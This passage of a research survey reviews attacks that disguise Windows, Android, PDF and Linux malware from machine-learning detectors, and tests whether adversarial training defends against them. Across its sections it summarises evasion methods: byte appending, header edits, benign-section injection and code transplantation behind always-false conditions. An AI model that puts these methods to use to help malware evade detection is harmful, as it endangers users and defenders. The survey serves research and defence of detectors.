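Because MalConv's score has no derivative with respect to a byte, the attack computes the gradient with respect to the vector that represents the byte. It draws a line from the current byte's vector in the direction that lowers the malware score. It picks the one of the 256 possible bytes whose vector lies closest to this line, on the side where the score falls. It does this for each appended byte in turn and repeats the pass up to 20 times.

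With 10,000 added bytes, the attack got 60% of 200 malicious files past MalConv. Adding random bytes had little effect. The added bytes took up about 1% of MalConv's million-byte input and made the average file about 3% longer. In one file that the researchers examined more closely, the attack repeatedly used a small group of byte values.

The target was a weaker MalConv than the original. The researchers trained it on half of about 13,000 files, and it detected only 85% of malware on average, with large differences between training runs. They also calculated the evasion rate over all the chosen files, so the 60% may include some that the detector had missed before the attack. However, they put the bytes at the end of each file, which made the attack weaker. The gradient was much larger near the beginning, where a few well-chosen bytes would have changed the score more.

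*Adversarial EXEmples* examines that possibility. Every Windows program begins with a header for MS-DOS, the operating system that Windows replaced, and current versions of Windows ignore nearly all of this header. An attacker can overwrite the ignored bytes, enlarge the header, or move the program's first section back to make room for new bytes in front of it. The last two changes require correcting addresses in the file, but the program itself stays the same.

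The researchers tried these edits on 104 malicious files, with each detector's threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the percentage of files that two networks still detected after a white-box attack. One is MalConv, and the other is a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. Both were trained on EMBER.

| Edit | Bytes the attacker controls | MalConv still detects | Deeper network still detects |
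|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite part of the old header | 58 | 23% | 85% |
| Overwrite all ignored bytes in it | 118–290 | 22% | 56% |
| Append bytes at the end | about 10,000 | 38% | 83% |
| Enlarge the old header | 630–4,386 | 7% | 11% |
| Move the first section back | 1,024–4,096 | 55% | 3% |

On EMBER's test files, MalConv detected 92% at this threshold and the deeper network 93%. Detection of these 104 files before the attack was probably lower, at least for MalConv. When the researchers tested MalConv on files with appended bytes chosen to fool other networks, it still detected 55% to 60%, so moving the first section may have had almost no effect on its detection rate.

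The best edit depends on the detector. Appending bytes to a file longer than 100 kilobytes does nothing against the deeper network, because the added bytes are not part of its input. Moving the first section works well against it, perhaps because it has learned to associate certain patterns with certain positions in a file. In MalConv, the gradient at the bytes in front of the first section was mostly zero, so it didn't show the attack how to change them. A black-box search without gradients did succeed there.

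*Adversarial EXEmples* also tests whether gradient methods from image recognition still succeed once their output becomes a real file. One attack is an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. It moves the byte vectors freely and converts them into bytes only at the end. Suppose byte 0 has the vector (1, 2) and byte 1 the vector (1, 5). The gradient may move the first vector to (1, 4.5), which belongs to no byte, so the attacker has to round it to (1, 5). Rounding many bytes at once can undo what the gradient achieved. MalConv still detected 52% of the files after this attack, but only 38% when the attacker made the small adaptation of converting to real bytes at every step. The two attacks could not change exactly the same bytes, but the first did worse even though it could also fill gaps between sections, which should have helped it.

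None of these edits had much effect on the decision trees trained on EMBER's features, which still detected at least 94% of the files prepared against the neural networks. Only a minority of the EMBER features depend on raw bytes.

### Benign content, with a price on size

The decision trees have no gradient to follow, so an attacker has to query them. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, made the queries more productive by adding material from benign programs instead of random bytes. They collected 75 data sections from such programs. The attacker decides what fraction of each to add, which gives a vector s of 75 numbers between 0 and 1, and solves

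minimise f(z ⊕ s) + λ·C(s), using at most T queries.

Here z ⊕ s is the malicious file with the chosen material added, f is the detector's score, and C(s) is the number of bytes added. The factor λ penalizes size, so a high λ produces smaller files that are easier to detect. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best ten candidates, mixes them in pairs, changes a few values at random and queries the detector again. The added material never runs, so the attacker needs no sandbox.

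Before the attack, the decision trees detected 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 3.9%, and MalConv detected 69% at 3.5%. Demetrio and colleagues then attacked with 500 malicious files, using about 500 queries per file. With a very low penalty on size, and the material added as new sections, the trees detected only 14% of the files and MalConv 4%. The files grew by an average of 1.2 megabytes in the attack on the trees and 0.9 megabytes in the one on MalConv. At the highest penalty, the additions shrank to about 360 kilobytes, and detection rose to 57% for the trees and 39% for MalConv.

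The attack worked almost as well when the detector returned a verdict but no score. The trees then detected 21% of the files, with 830 kilobytes added. Without a score, the search has to find a variant that evades detection before it can start reducing the variant's size.

A query to the trees took 0.6 seconds and one to MalConv about 0.9, so 500 queries took between five and eight minutes. Demetrio and colleagues compare this with earlier attacks that run every candidate in a sandbox and need almost four minutes for 100 queries. They state that their own attack makes 1,400 queries in that time, but at the query times they measured, it could make only about 260 to 400. Based on those measured times, the sandbox made each query roughly three to four times slower. This comparison is rough because nobody published the hardware used for the earlier figure.

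Packing changes most of a file without changing its behaviour, yet it can be useless to the attacker. Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs with UPX, a common packing tool. The malware's scores hardly changed, while those of the benign programs rose towards "malicious". The researchers suspect that the training data contained many packed malicious files and few packed benign ones. The result may not hold for a packer absent from the detectors' training data.

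### Transplanting code between Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their theory on DREBIN, with an attack that has considerable side effects. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly across the features. No single feature then counts for much, so an attacker has to change more features.

The dataset contains 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. An app counted as benign if none of the antivirus scanners on the website VirusTotal flagged it, and as malicious if at least four did. The dataset excludes apps with one to three detections, so it contains few borderline cases.

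The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and first builds a store of benign code. For each of the 500 features that most strongly indicate a benign app, the attacker looks for up to five apps that contain it and extracts the code with that feature, everything this code calls, and the statements that prepare its inputs. The attacker then places each piece in an almost empty app to see which other features it adds, and discards pieces that would raise the malware score overall.

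To disguise a malicious app, the attacker works out which new features each piece of code would add and ranks the pieces by how much they would lower the app's malware score. In early trials, the added code brought in suspiciously many permissions, so Pierazzi and colleagues allowed each piece at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. The attacker selects pieces until the predicted score is low enough, then inserts them all at once and checks how the detector classifies the finished app.

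Pierazzi and colleagues kept the inserted code from running by placing it behind conditions that are always false. They built these conditions from random logic puzzles that program analysis cannot easily solve, and confirmed for each app that a standard code optimiser had not recognised and removed them.

#### The random split and the excluded apps

Pierazzi and colleagues trained the detector on a random two-thirds of the apps and tested it on the rest. If they had split the apps by date, some newer malware would have evaded detection because of concept drift, and they could not have separated that effect from the effect of the attack. They also consider a random split harder for the attacker, because the detector has trained on the same kinds of apps it is tested on. They used only one split because running all the configurations took about a month.

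The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. DREBIN detected 5,330 of them, about 90%, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69%. Only the detected apps needed attacking, since the rest already evaded the detector. In one version of the attack, the app's score only had to cross the detection threshold, and in the other it had to reach a level typical of benign apps.

| Detector and aim of the attack | Apps attacked | Transplants without tool errors | Evasion among those |
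|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, cross the threshold | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, reach a typical benign score | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, cross the threshold | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, reach a typical benign score | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% excludes all apps whose transplant failed with an error. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these errors to bugs in FlowDroid, the research software they used to modify the apps. For example, it could not write large apps built for old versions of Android. They argue that such errors don't reflect the limits of the attack, and an attacker with better software would indeed fail on fewer apps.

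However, the errors became more frequent as the attack had to change more features, rising from about one app in ten to more than one in four. The third column shows the evasion rate for an attacker who uses this software. The hardened detector did make failure more likely, but an attacker who can produce a disguised app in nearly three out of four attempts has little reason to give up.

Inserting the code into each app usually took less than 100 seconds, and never more than about 33 minutes, on a server with 48 virtual processors. The attacker has to build the store of code beforehand, but can reuse it for every app until the detector's weights change substantially.

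#### Why counting features overstated Sec-SVM's robustness

An attacker inserts pieces of code, and one piece can change many features, so the number of changed features can overstate the attacker's effort. The original evaluation of Sec-SVM used this number to measure effort, much as image researchers measure the size of δ. The defence worked by that measure, since attacks on Sec-SVM had to change more features.

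Suppose an app has a score of +3.0 and each of the best benign features is worth −1.5. The attacker needs two of them to bring the score down to zero. If a hardened detector limits every weight to 0.25, the attacker needs twelve features, six times as many. But if each piece of added code brings in five such features, the attacker's work grows only by half, from two pieces to three.

The finished apps support this explanation. Pierazzi and colleagues compared several statistics of these apps with those of benign apps. Apps altered to evade Sec-SVM tended to have somewhat higher values than those altered to evade DREBIN, but the difference was small. In both groups, the vast majority stayed within the limits that contain 99.7% of benign apps. Side effects, which seem like a nuisance to the attacker in the theory, can therefore also save the attacker work when the side-effect features happen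 to be benign.

### Detectors that record behaviour

Some detectors run a program and record what it does, so code that never runs cannot mislead them. *Tarallo* is an attack on detectors of this kind, which take as input the sequence of calls a program makes to Windows, for instance to open a file or contact a server. The attacker can add calls but not remove any, because the malware needs the ones it already makes.

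The attack uses the gradient to find where in the sequence an extra call would matter most, and then to choose the call. It cannot delete calls, but it can interrupt a suspicious series by adding them. The researchers first tested it only on recorded sequences, against a neural network with a reported accuracy of 97%. When the attack could lengthen a sequence by at most 20%, it succeeded for 97% of the 2,708 malicious programs in one collection, while random additions succeeded for 27%. With looser limits, it succeeded for almost 99% and needed an average of 27 extra calls, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

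The attacker turns a sequence into a program by modifying the compiled file so that it makes the extra calls when run. But the program may not repeat the recorded sequence, because its calls vary with the state of the machine, the network and the timing of parallel tasks. An extra call may therefore end up in the wrong place. A digital photograph, by contrast, has the same pixels each time a classifier reads it.

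The researchers tried two remedies. The first based the attack on the longest of five recorded runs, and the second looked for additions that worked for all the recorded runs together. They then ran each modified program five more times and counted the runs that the detector labelled benign. Across all programs, the first remedy succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and the second in 65% to 87%, depending on how many calls the attack could add. The highest success rate, 99%, came from only 73 runs of programs for which few extra calls were available, with sequences lengthened by at most 5%.

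The total number of runs in these results rises with the limit on added calls, which suggests that the results cover only programs for which the attack had found a solution within the limit. If so, the share of all malware that an attacker could disguise would be smaller than these results imply.

Against a second detector, which the attacker did not know, 47% to 63% of runs succeeded. At the 0.1% false positive rate its designers recommend, this detector failed to recognise the original malware in the collection, so the researchers lowered its threshold until it flagged between 10% and 33% of benign programs. A detector with that many false alarms is unusable, so the black-box success rates are weak evidence of how well such attacks would work in practice.

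### Linux programs as pictures

*Q-MALDetect* (El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues, 2026) reports separate success rates for attacks on feature vectors and for attacks that produce a rebuilt file. The detector treats the first 50,176 bytes of a Linux program as a 224-by-224-pixel greyscale image. A conventional neural network processes the image and passes its output to a small simulated quantum circuit, which contributes to the verdict.

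Because the input is an image, standard image attacks apply directly. El Maouaki and colleagues let these attacks shift each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half byte values. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 42.3% of the malware the detector had recognised, and the iterative method of Mądry and colleagues on 52.3%. A combination of the two succeeded on 78.7%, but could shift a pixel up to twice as far. All three attacks may change any byte, including the program's instructions, so there is no reason to expect the altered programs to run.

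The other attacks insert instructions that do nothing. The attacker puts them at a point in the code that influences the verdict, then corrects the addresses that the insertion shifted. This succeeded for 32.9% of the files that the researchers could rebuild, so the overall rate is lower if some files could not be rebuilt.

Keeping the program intact can explain only part of the fall from 78.7% to 32.9%. The image attacks could change every pixel in the direction of the gradient, while the attacker who kept the program working could make only one kind of edit at one place in the file. El Maouaki and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly. An attacker who also edited the file's empty spaces and headers might succeed more often.

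The choice of inserted instructions also seemed to matter little. An attacker who learned from experience which ones to insert succeeded for 29.8% of the files, no better than one who chose at random. This is probably because any insertion moves all the later bytes and so shifts the rest of the picture. The program still works after its code moves, as long as the addresses are right, but its picture changes almost everywhere. An attack that preserves functionality can therefore be far larger, measured in pixels, than an image attack could be.

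The experiment was small, with 1,300 programs, only 100 of them used for the attacks. The detector's 97.2% accuracy was measured on the files it was trained on. The exact rates would probably differ for a detector trained on a large collection.

### How researchers checked that the malware still worked

Most of these results depend on an argument that the edit cannot change what the program does. For bytes appended to a file, the argument is simple and usually right, although it assumes that the program never reads or checks its own file. The argument is weaker for more complicated edits. *Adversarial EXEmples* describes an earlier attack that made the program start in newly added code and then jump to the original code. If Windows loads the program at an unexpected address, the jump can go to the wrong place and crash the program.

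Inserted code can also run in ways that are easy to overlook. For instance, an Android app can declare that it opens PDF files, and the user may then choose it to open one. If an attacker transplanted such a declaration, the user could start benign code that was never meant to run. Pierazzi and colleagues noticed this and left these declarations out, but making an attack safe by construction depends on its designer anticipating all such cases.

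Testing can reveal mistakes in the argument, but the tests varied in what they covered. *Adversarial EXEmples* tested its edits on a Windows 10 machine during development but did not run all 104 altered files. El Maouaki and colleagues used software to re-read each rebuilt program and confirm that its structure was valid, but they launched only some harmless programs rebuilt in the same way. Their 32.9% is therefore a rate among structurally valid malware files that were not shown to run. A wrongly repaired address could make a program crash even if its structure is valid.

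Pierazzi and colleagues ran a smoke test on each altered app. The test catches an app that crashes at once, but not one that fails a day later when it tries to send an expensive text message. To rule out such later failures, they rely on the inserted code never running.

The sandbox in the PDF attack tested for the harmful behavior itself, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. It can still miss a second harmful function that leaves no trace on the network. If the original malware stays inactive under observation, the test also can't show whether the altered version has lost any of its functions.

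*Tarallo* uses the most elaborate check. The researchers ran each program five times before the change and five times after, and recorded the calls it made and their inputs. They counted functionality as preserved if every call that appeared in all five original runs also appeared in at least one modified run. This held in 89% of cases.

*Tarallo* calls the 89% a lower bound, because some of the other programs may have behaved differently only by chance. But the check could also make the figure too high, because it ignores the order of the calls and anything the original did in only some of its runs, which could include the harmful part. The evasion rates may also include malware that no longer worked, since they count every run that the detector labelled benign, whether or not the program passed the check. A damaged program that stops early makes fewer calls and may look benign for that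 reason.

These weaknesses matter most for attacks that rewrite or move code. They matter least for attacks that append bytes or change unused headers, since these edits are unlikely to break the program. The highest evasion rates for static detectors come mainly from these safer edits, so better checks would probably not lower those rates much.

### Rarer, costlier or merely different

*Tarallo* comes closest to comparing the same attack with and without a working program. When sequences could grow by at most 20%, the attack succeeded for 97% of recorded sequences. With real programs and the same limit, it succeeded in 57% of runs with one remedy and 75% with the other. The real programs also had fewer calls available and varied from run to run. Both differences come from working with a program instead of a vector, so the drop is a fair estimate of how much this lowers the success rate against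 detectors that record behaviour.

There is much less sign of this for static detectors. Demetrio and colleagues cut the decision trees' detection rate from 95% to 14%, and every Android app that the software produced got past both DREBIN and Sec-SVM. Each file took a few minutes of computing. Building tools that can take a program apart and put it back together took considerable work, but the attacker has to do that only once, and researchers have since published much of it.

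The main reason is that a file may grow. An image attacker has to stop once every pixel has changed by the bound ε, but a malware author who has added 300 kilobytes without success can add another 300. The strongest attack on the decision trees added 1.2 megabytes, which would more than quadruple the size of the average file in the MalConv experiment, about 340 kilobytes.

File growth also has limits. A detector may read only the beginning of a file, very large files may attract attention, and more insertions mean more software errors. But these limits depend on the detector and the attacker's tools, whereas the researcher fixes ε in advance. The number of changed features or bytes is therefore a poor measure of how safe a static detector is. Against such detectors, having to keep the program working mainly changes the form of the attack. The attacker leaves the harmful code as it is and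 surrounds it with material that makes the whole file look benign.

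## Defence experiments: does hardening from image recognition carry over?

A defender who knows how attackers disguise malware can apply adversarial training by making disguised examples in advance and training the detector on them. These can be altered feature vectors, which take a fraction of a second to produce but may not correspond to any real file, or altered programs, which are real but slow to make. If training on altered feature vectors protected against real attacks, defenders could use the methods of image recognition almost unchanged.

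### The price of the inner step

Adversarial training is a min-max problem, which means that one optimisation sits inside another:

minimise over θ the average, across training examples (x, y), of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ].

The inner maximisation is the attack on the current model. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the model classifies even the worst case correctly. Each adjustment also changes the worst case, so the defender has to keep repeating the attack. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, put the computation required at eight to ten times that of ordinary training for a neural network.

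That is affordable for images, where the inner step consists of a few gradient calculations. For programs, the permitted changes are valid sequences of edits T, and the problem becomes:

minimise over θ the average, across training files (z, y), of [ max L(θ, φ(T(z)), y) over all valid T ].

There is no gradient with respect to T, so the defender must search by trial and may have to build and run each candidate. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed both approaches on Windows malware. The repeated-step gradient attack of Mądry and colleagues took 0.002 seconds to alter a feature vector. AIMED, a genetic search that edits the file and runs it in a sandbox, took 45 seconds per file, or 22,650 times as long. At these speeds, a single machine would need 52 days to alter 100,000 programs once each, but less than four minutes to alter their feature vectors. For text and network traffic, the realistic attacks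 were only about four to eight times slower than the unrealistic ones.

Many malware researchers therefore use a simpler procedure called adversarial retraining. They attack a trained detector, add the examples that evade it to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrain it, sometimes for several rounds. This also works for detectors without gradients, such as decision trees.

### PDF detectors and the features an attacker cannot give up

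Tong, Li and colleagues made the first of two direct comparisons in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017, final version 2019). They wanted to protect PDF detectors against EvadeML, a genetic search by Xu, Qi and Evans that can insert, delete and swap objects in a real file.

Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, use a document's structure. Each feature records whether the file contains a particular chain of references from the top of the document tree to an object. SL2013 uses 6,087 such features and Hidost 961. The other two detectors are versions of PDFrate, which uses metadata and content such as keyword counts. Both have 135 features, but one keeps them as numbers and the other records only whether each is zero.

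Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors in two ways. In one, they ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, added the evading versions to the training data and retrained, for up to ten rounds. In the other, they altered the feature vectors directly by minimising

f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²,

where x_M is the vector of the original malicious file and λ sets a price on changes. Nothing in this formula ensures that a PDF file with the vector x exists. They then attacked every detector with EvadeML, starting from 100 other malicious files. The table gives the evasion rates. Its last column belongs to an improved version of the vector method.

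| Detector | No hardening | Trained on real altered files | Trained on altered vectors | Altered vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 84% | 4% | 38% | 13% |
| Hidost (structure) | 98% | 2% | 30% | 0% |
| PDFrate, numbers | 98% | 4% | 0% | not applicable |
| PDFrate, zero or not | 0% | not needed | 0% | 0% |

Training on altered feature vectors protected PDFrate completely but left the structural detectors open to about a third of the attacks. Tong and colleagues were surprised to find that recording only whether each PDFrate feature was zero stopped EvadeML without any adversarial training, perhaps because a count is easier to change than to bring to zero. The choice of features can evidently protect a detector as well as hardening does.

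The improved method uses conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without losing the malicious function. For example, a harmful script has to be stored in the document and something has to start it, so the reference path to a script that runs on opening tends to survive every successful attack. The path to the document's pages also tends to survive, although benign files have one too. An automated procedure found eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the version of PDFrate with binary features. Tong and colleagues then repeated the vector attack while holding every conserved feature at its original value.

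This constraint should help because it at least keeps the features the malware needs in the training examples. Without it, the search can make a vector look benign by deleting the script, and the defender then labels the resulting harmless document malicious and trains on it.

Conserved features partly overlap with the features that best separate malicious from benign files, but the two sets differ. Many malicious PDFs lack an author's name, for instance, but only because the attacker didn't bother to add one. Tong and colleagues trained a classifier on the eight statistically most useful features of SL2013, just three of which were conserved, and EvadeML evaded it easily. A detector limited to the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely but performed poorly on ordinary malware, missing 11% of it at a false positive rate of 4%.

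The defence's success depends on which features are held fixed. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, evasion of SL2013 fell to 0%, a better result than with the automated list. The same approach left evasion of Hidost at 47%.

They also tried five further attacks, and the detectors trained on real files did badly. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose benign features to add, always evaded most of the detectors hardened against EvadeML but never evaded those hardened with conserved features. That result applies only to feature vectors, because nobody turned MalGAN's vectors into PDF files. An attack that plants malicious code in a benign document did use real files, and it also defeated most of the detectors hardened against EvadeML. A last attack encoded keywords so that PDFrate's feature extraction no longer recognised them,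 which hid the conserved features. The detector that relied on those features alone missed every file, while the one retrained on altered vectors with those features fixed missed 2%.

Realistic files therefore don't always make good training data. EvadeML produced real files, but they all came from one search and 40 starting points, and the detectors learned to recognise what that search produced. The vector attack produced a much wider range of examples. With only 100 test files, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 0% and 100% evasion under other attacks is too large to be chance.

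### Text, network traffic and Windows programs

Dyrmishi and colleagues made the other comparison in three domains. In each domain, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then attacked both with the realistic method. The table shows the share of attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly.

| Data | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
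|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| Text: news | 16% | 17% | 26% |
| Botnet traffic: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Rbot | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Virut | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

For text, the realistic attack replaces words with synonyms, so that a "poorly executed comedy" becomes a "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack replaces characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". Training on the misspellings helped, but much less than training on synonyms, and using four times as many misspellings didn't help further.

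A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and the detectors in this test look for one in statistics about network traffic. These statistics obey arithmetic rules. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, produces feature vectors that follow these rules. The gradient attack ignored the rules, and none of its vectors satisfied all of them, yet training on those vectors protected the detectors completely against FENCE. But FENCE also works on feature vectors, so the test did not include traffic that an attacker had actually sent.

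On Windows malware, training on examples that took little compute to generate did not help. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, with 24,222 features. Since a random forest has no gradient, Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the gradient attack on a separate neural network. They also tried a genetic search called MoEvA2 that preserves known dependencies, such as the rule that a program cannot have more individual imports than its total import count. All the vectors from this search satisfied the rules, but after training on them the model detected 76% of the files altered by AIMED, no more than before. Raising the number of low-compute examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Training on 1,500 files altered by AIMED raised the share to 95%.

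#### Why the answers differ

To explain this, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the two kinds of attack move an example. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. They measured distance by

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x_nn − x‖,

where x̂ is the altered vector and x_nn is the nearest original example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the example as far as its nearest benign neighbour.

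For text and botnet traffic, the unrealistic and realistic attacks changed the inputs in nearly the same direction, with average similarities between 0.88 and 0.97. In the botnet data set examined more closely, both attacks relied mainly on one feature, the bytes sent from port 443, so training against either attack fixed the same weakness. For Windows malware, the similarity was only 0.39. The gradient attack shifted almost every feature slightly and covered 0.02 of the distance to the nearest benign file. AIMED covered 42 times that distance. It changed 266 features in every file, many of them related to imported functions, while MoEvA2 changed little except byte frequencies.

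This also shows that a vector can satisfy every known rule and still be poor training material if real attacks produce different vectors. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues limited how far the vector attacks could move, so the experiment shows that training on small changes to vectors fails to protect a malware detector. It does not show that larger changes would fail too. The vector attack on PDF files penalised larger changes but set no fixed limit on them, and it searched for the most benign-looking result. That may be why training on it gave so much better protection, although the detectors and file formats also differed.

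The 95% probably also overstates how well the realistic training works, because the test used the same attack as the training. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues confirmed that training on one synonym attack protects against another. They had no second attack on real Windows files, and the experience with EvadeML gives reason to doubt that the protection would carry over there.

### Training on edits that a program can undergo

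Later work looked for ways to make realistic training practical. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model that a well-known antivirus company uses as one component of its product. The model reads a sandbox's report on a program, which lists the files the program touched, the commands it executed and so on. The attacker was a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and reward which actions succeed. It could add entries to any of the report's 13 categories but could not remove any. It could also replace entries in every category except the library functions the program looks up, where a replacement might break the malware. If it renamed a file in one place, the name changed everywhere else in the report.

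In each of 15 rounds, the agent attacked the model, and the researchers retrained the model on the reports that evaded it. They then trained a new agent from scratch against the final version to test whether the model could resist more than the old agent's attacks.

With up to 2,000 changes per report, the new agent got 80% of the malware past the original model, 72% past a model hardened with a gradient attack, and 1.6% past the model trained on feasible changes. With up to 1,000 changes, the rates were 74%, 72% and 0%.

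The researchers sped up the inner step by editing the reports instead of the programs. Editing the reports took 45 hours, whereas running each altered program for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years in total. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that a defender, unlike an attacker, needs only the features that working malware would have, not the malware itself.

This depends on the list of edits being correct and complete. The researchers checked the edits by modifying the sandbox's monitoring software to produce them and examining a handful of runs by hand, but they did not build a disguised version of each program. Their malware came from only three families and ran without a network connection, and the new agent could make exactly the same edits as the old one. They also proved that a model is safe on a share p of the malware if the best possible attacker fails on that share.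 But reinforcement learning may not find the best attacker, so this guarantee is weaker than those from analysing the detector itself.

#### A stronger attack on Android detectors

*REPLICANT* applies the same idea to Android apps and also tests the effect of giving the attacker new edits. Its agent transplants pieces of benign code, as Pierazzi and colleagues did, but first learns on a substitute detector which pieces to add and when to submit the app. It receives only a verdict from the target. The substitute and target could differ in type, features and training period. Across 1,764 combinations of the two, the agent evaded detection with 78.8% of the malware within 20 queries, using 7.4 on average. The best earlier Android attack achieved 65.2% under the same conditions.

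When the researchers submitted the apps that had evaded the substitute to the target, only 43.3% evaded it. An attacker therefore gains more by learning how to disguise malware in general than by collecting disguised files. The researchers calculated each piece of code's effect on the features beforehand instead of building every app, so these rates do not account for software errors during transplantation. The same shortcut lets a defender produce each training example with little computation.

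In the defence experiment, the researchers hardened seven detectors in 15 rounds, once with their own agent and once with the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. They then attacked the hardened detectors with both. Both attackers had full knowledge of the detectors.

| Detectors hardened with | Evasion rate of the REPLICANT agent | Evasion rate of the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
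| The REPLICANT agent | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Both attacks use the same pieces of code, so realism cannot explain the gap. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues always picks the piece that lowers the score most, so it keeps producing similar apps. The agent tries many combinations while it learns, and all its successes go into the training data. As with PDF files, the variety of the training examples seems to have protected the detectors. The averages include some failures. After being hardened with the agent, one detector still missed 51% of the malware altered by Pierazzi and colleagues' method.

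The protection also largely failed against attacks that could use pieces of code left out of the hardening. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half the pieces. An agent evaded them with 8.7% of the malware when restricted to the same half, and with 91.3% when given all the pieces. Image models have a similar weakness when an attacker exceeds the ε used in training, but an Android attacker can get new pieces of code simply by taking apart more benign apps.

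### Attackers who take the defence into account

A defence may also look strong because the test attacks were weak. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* examines this for Android detectors. Some of the defences it covers have a second model that raises an alarm if a feature vector looks tampered with. An attack that ignores the alarm tends to set it off. An adaptive attack looks for a vector x′ that satisfies both models, by minimising

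L(x′, benign) + C·max(ψ(x′) − τ, −κ).

L is low when the detector classifies the vector as benign, ψ is the alarm model's output, and τ is the alarm threshold. The weight C balances the two aims, and κ is a margin below the threshold.

Four defences with such an alarm missed more than 90% of the malware after fewer than ten feature changes, and all of it within 20. Two adversarially trained detectors took more changes to evade, but with no limit on changes, the attack got 99.5% and 96.6% of the malware past them. The strongest defence, PAD-SMA, combines adversarial training with an alarm. In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 gradient attacks got more than 16.6% of the malware past it. The new attack got 36% past it with fewer than ten changes, 90% with up to 50, and 94.6% with no limit.

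Part of the earlier robustness came from how attackers rounded their results. Android features are 0 or 1, while a gradient attack may propose a value of 0.3, which ordinary rounding turns back into 0. With the best of the older rounding methods, one standard image attack evaded an undefended neural network with 49% of the malware. A new method that prioritises some changes over others raised the rate to 100%. Against PAD-SMA, it raised the rate from 8% to 37%. Because malware features are discrete, unlike those of images, a careless test can badly overstate a detector's robustness.

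These experiments all took place in feature space. The results refute the claim that the defences withstand feature-space attacks, but they don't show how often an attacker could evade the defences with a real app.

### Attacking the same malware

Comparing two detectors by their evasion rates can make the worse one look better, because each rate covers only the malware that the detector caught before the attack. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious files. Detector A catches 900 of them, and the attacker hides 270 of those, an evasion rate of 30%. Detector B catches only the 400 most obvious files, and the attacker hides 60 of those, a rate of 15%. B looks twice as robust, but after the attack it catches 340 files and A catches 630. If A also caught those 400 files and the attacker hid only 20 of them from it, A's evasion rate on the same files would be 5%, compared with B's 15%, so A would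 be more robust.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, avoid the problem by attacking only the common malware set,

C = {malicious z : fᵢ(z) ≥ τᵢ for every compared detector i}.

Every detector then faces the same files, which makes the comparison fair. *REPLICANT* follows the same rule. But the weakest detector largely determines which files remain. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.5%, only 54 files were left for September 2024, a month for which the collection holds 1,337 malicious programs. These are the files that every detector finds easiest, so the attack would probably do better on the rest. Readers still need the ordinary detection rate to know how much malware a detector stops.

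Li and colleagues studied a detector that adapts to concept drift. Every month, it trains on older labelled programs and 500 newly labelled ones, and learns to represent both in a similar way. It converts programs into pictures and uses a neural network first trained on photographs. Researchers can therefore apply image-recognition methods unchanged and test whether they help against altered programs.

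The researchers used a gradient attack and MalGuise. The gradient attack shifts every pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of the range and ignores the program. MalGuise edits the file, redirecting function calls through an added section that contains instructions that have no effect. The gradient attack evaded the undefended detector every time, while MalGuise evaded it with 13% of the malware. That rate is low because of the detector, since MalGuise evaded MalConv with more than 90% of the same test files. Li and colleagues suggest that a network trained on photographs is not very sensitive to small, scattered changes in a picture.

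Training against the gradient attack cut its success rate to as little as 3.2%, and training on files altered by MalGuise cut MalGuise's from 13% to about 5%. Neither defence worked against the other attack. The gradient attack still evaded the MalGuise-trained detectors every time. At false positive rates of 1% and 2%, MalGuise did at least about as well against most of the detectors trained against the gradient attack as against the undefended one. MalGuise's 13% success rate left little room for improvement, but if hardening from image recognition carried over, it should have lowered that rate at least somewhat.

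Protection was also narrow when attacks changed pixels rather than programs. At a false positive rate of 2%, even the best detector trained with pixel shifts of up to 2/255 missed 70% of malware on average when the attack could use shifts of up to 8/255. The best detector trained with the larger shifts missed 9%.

### What hardening costs on ordinary files

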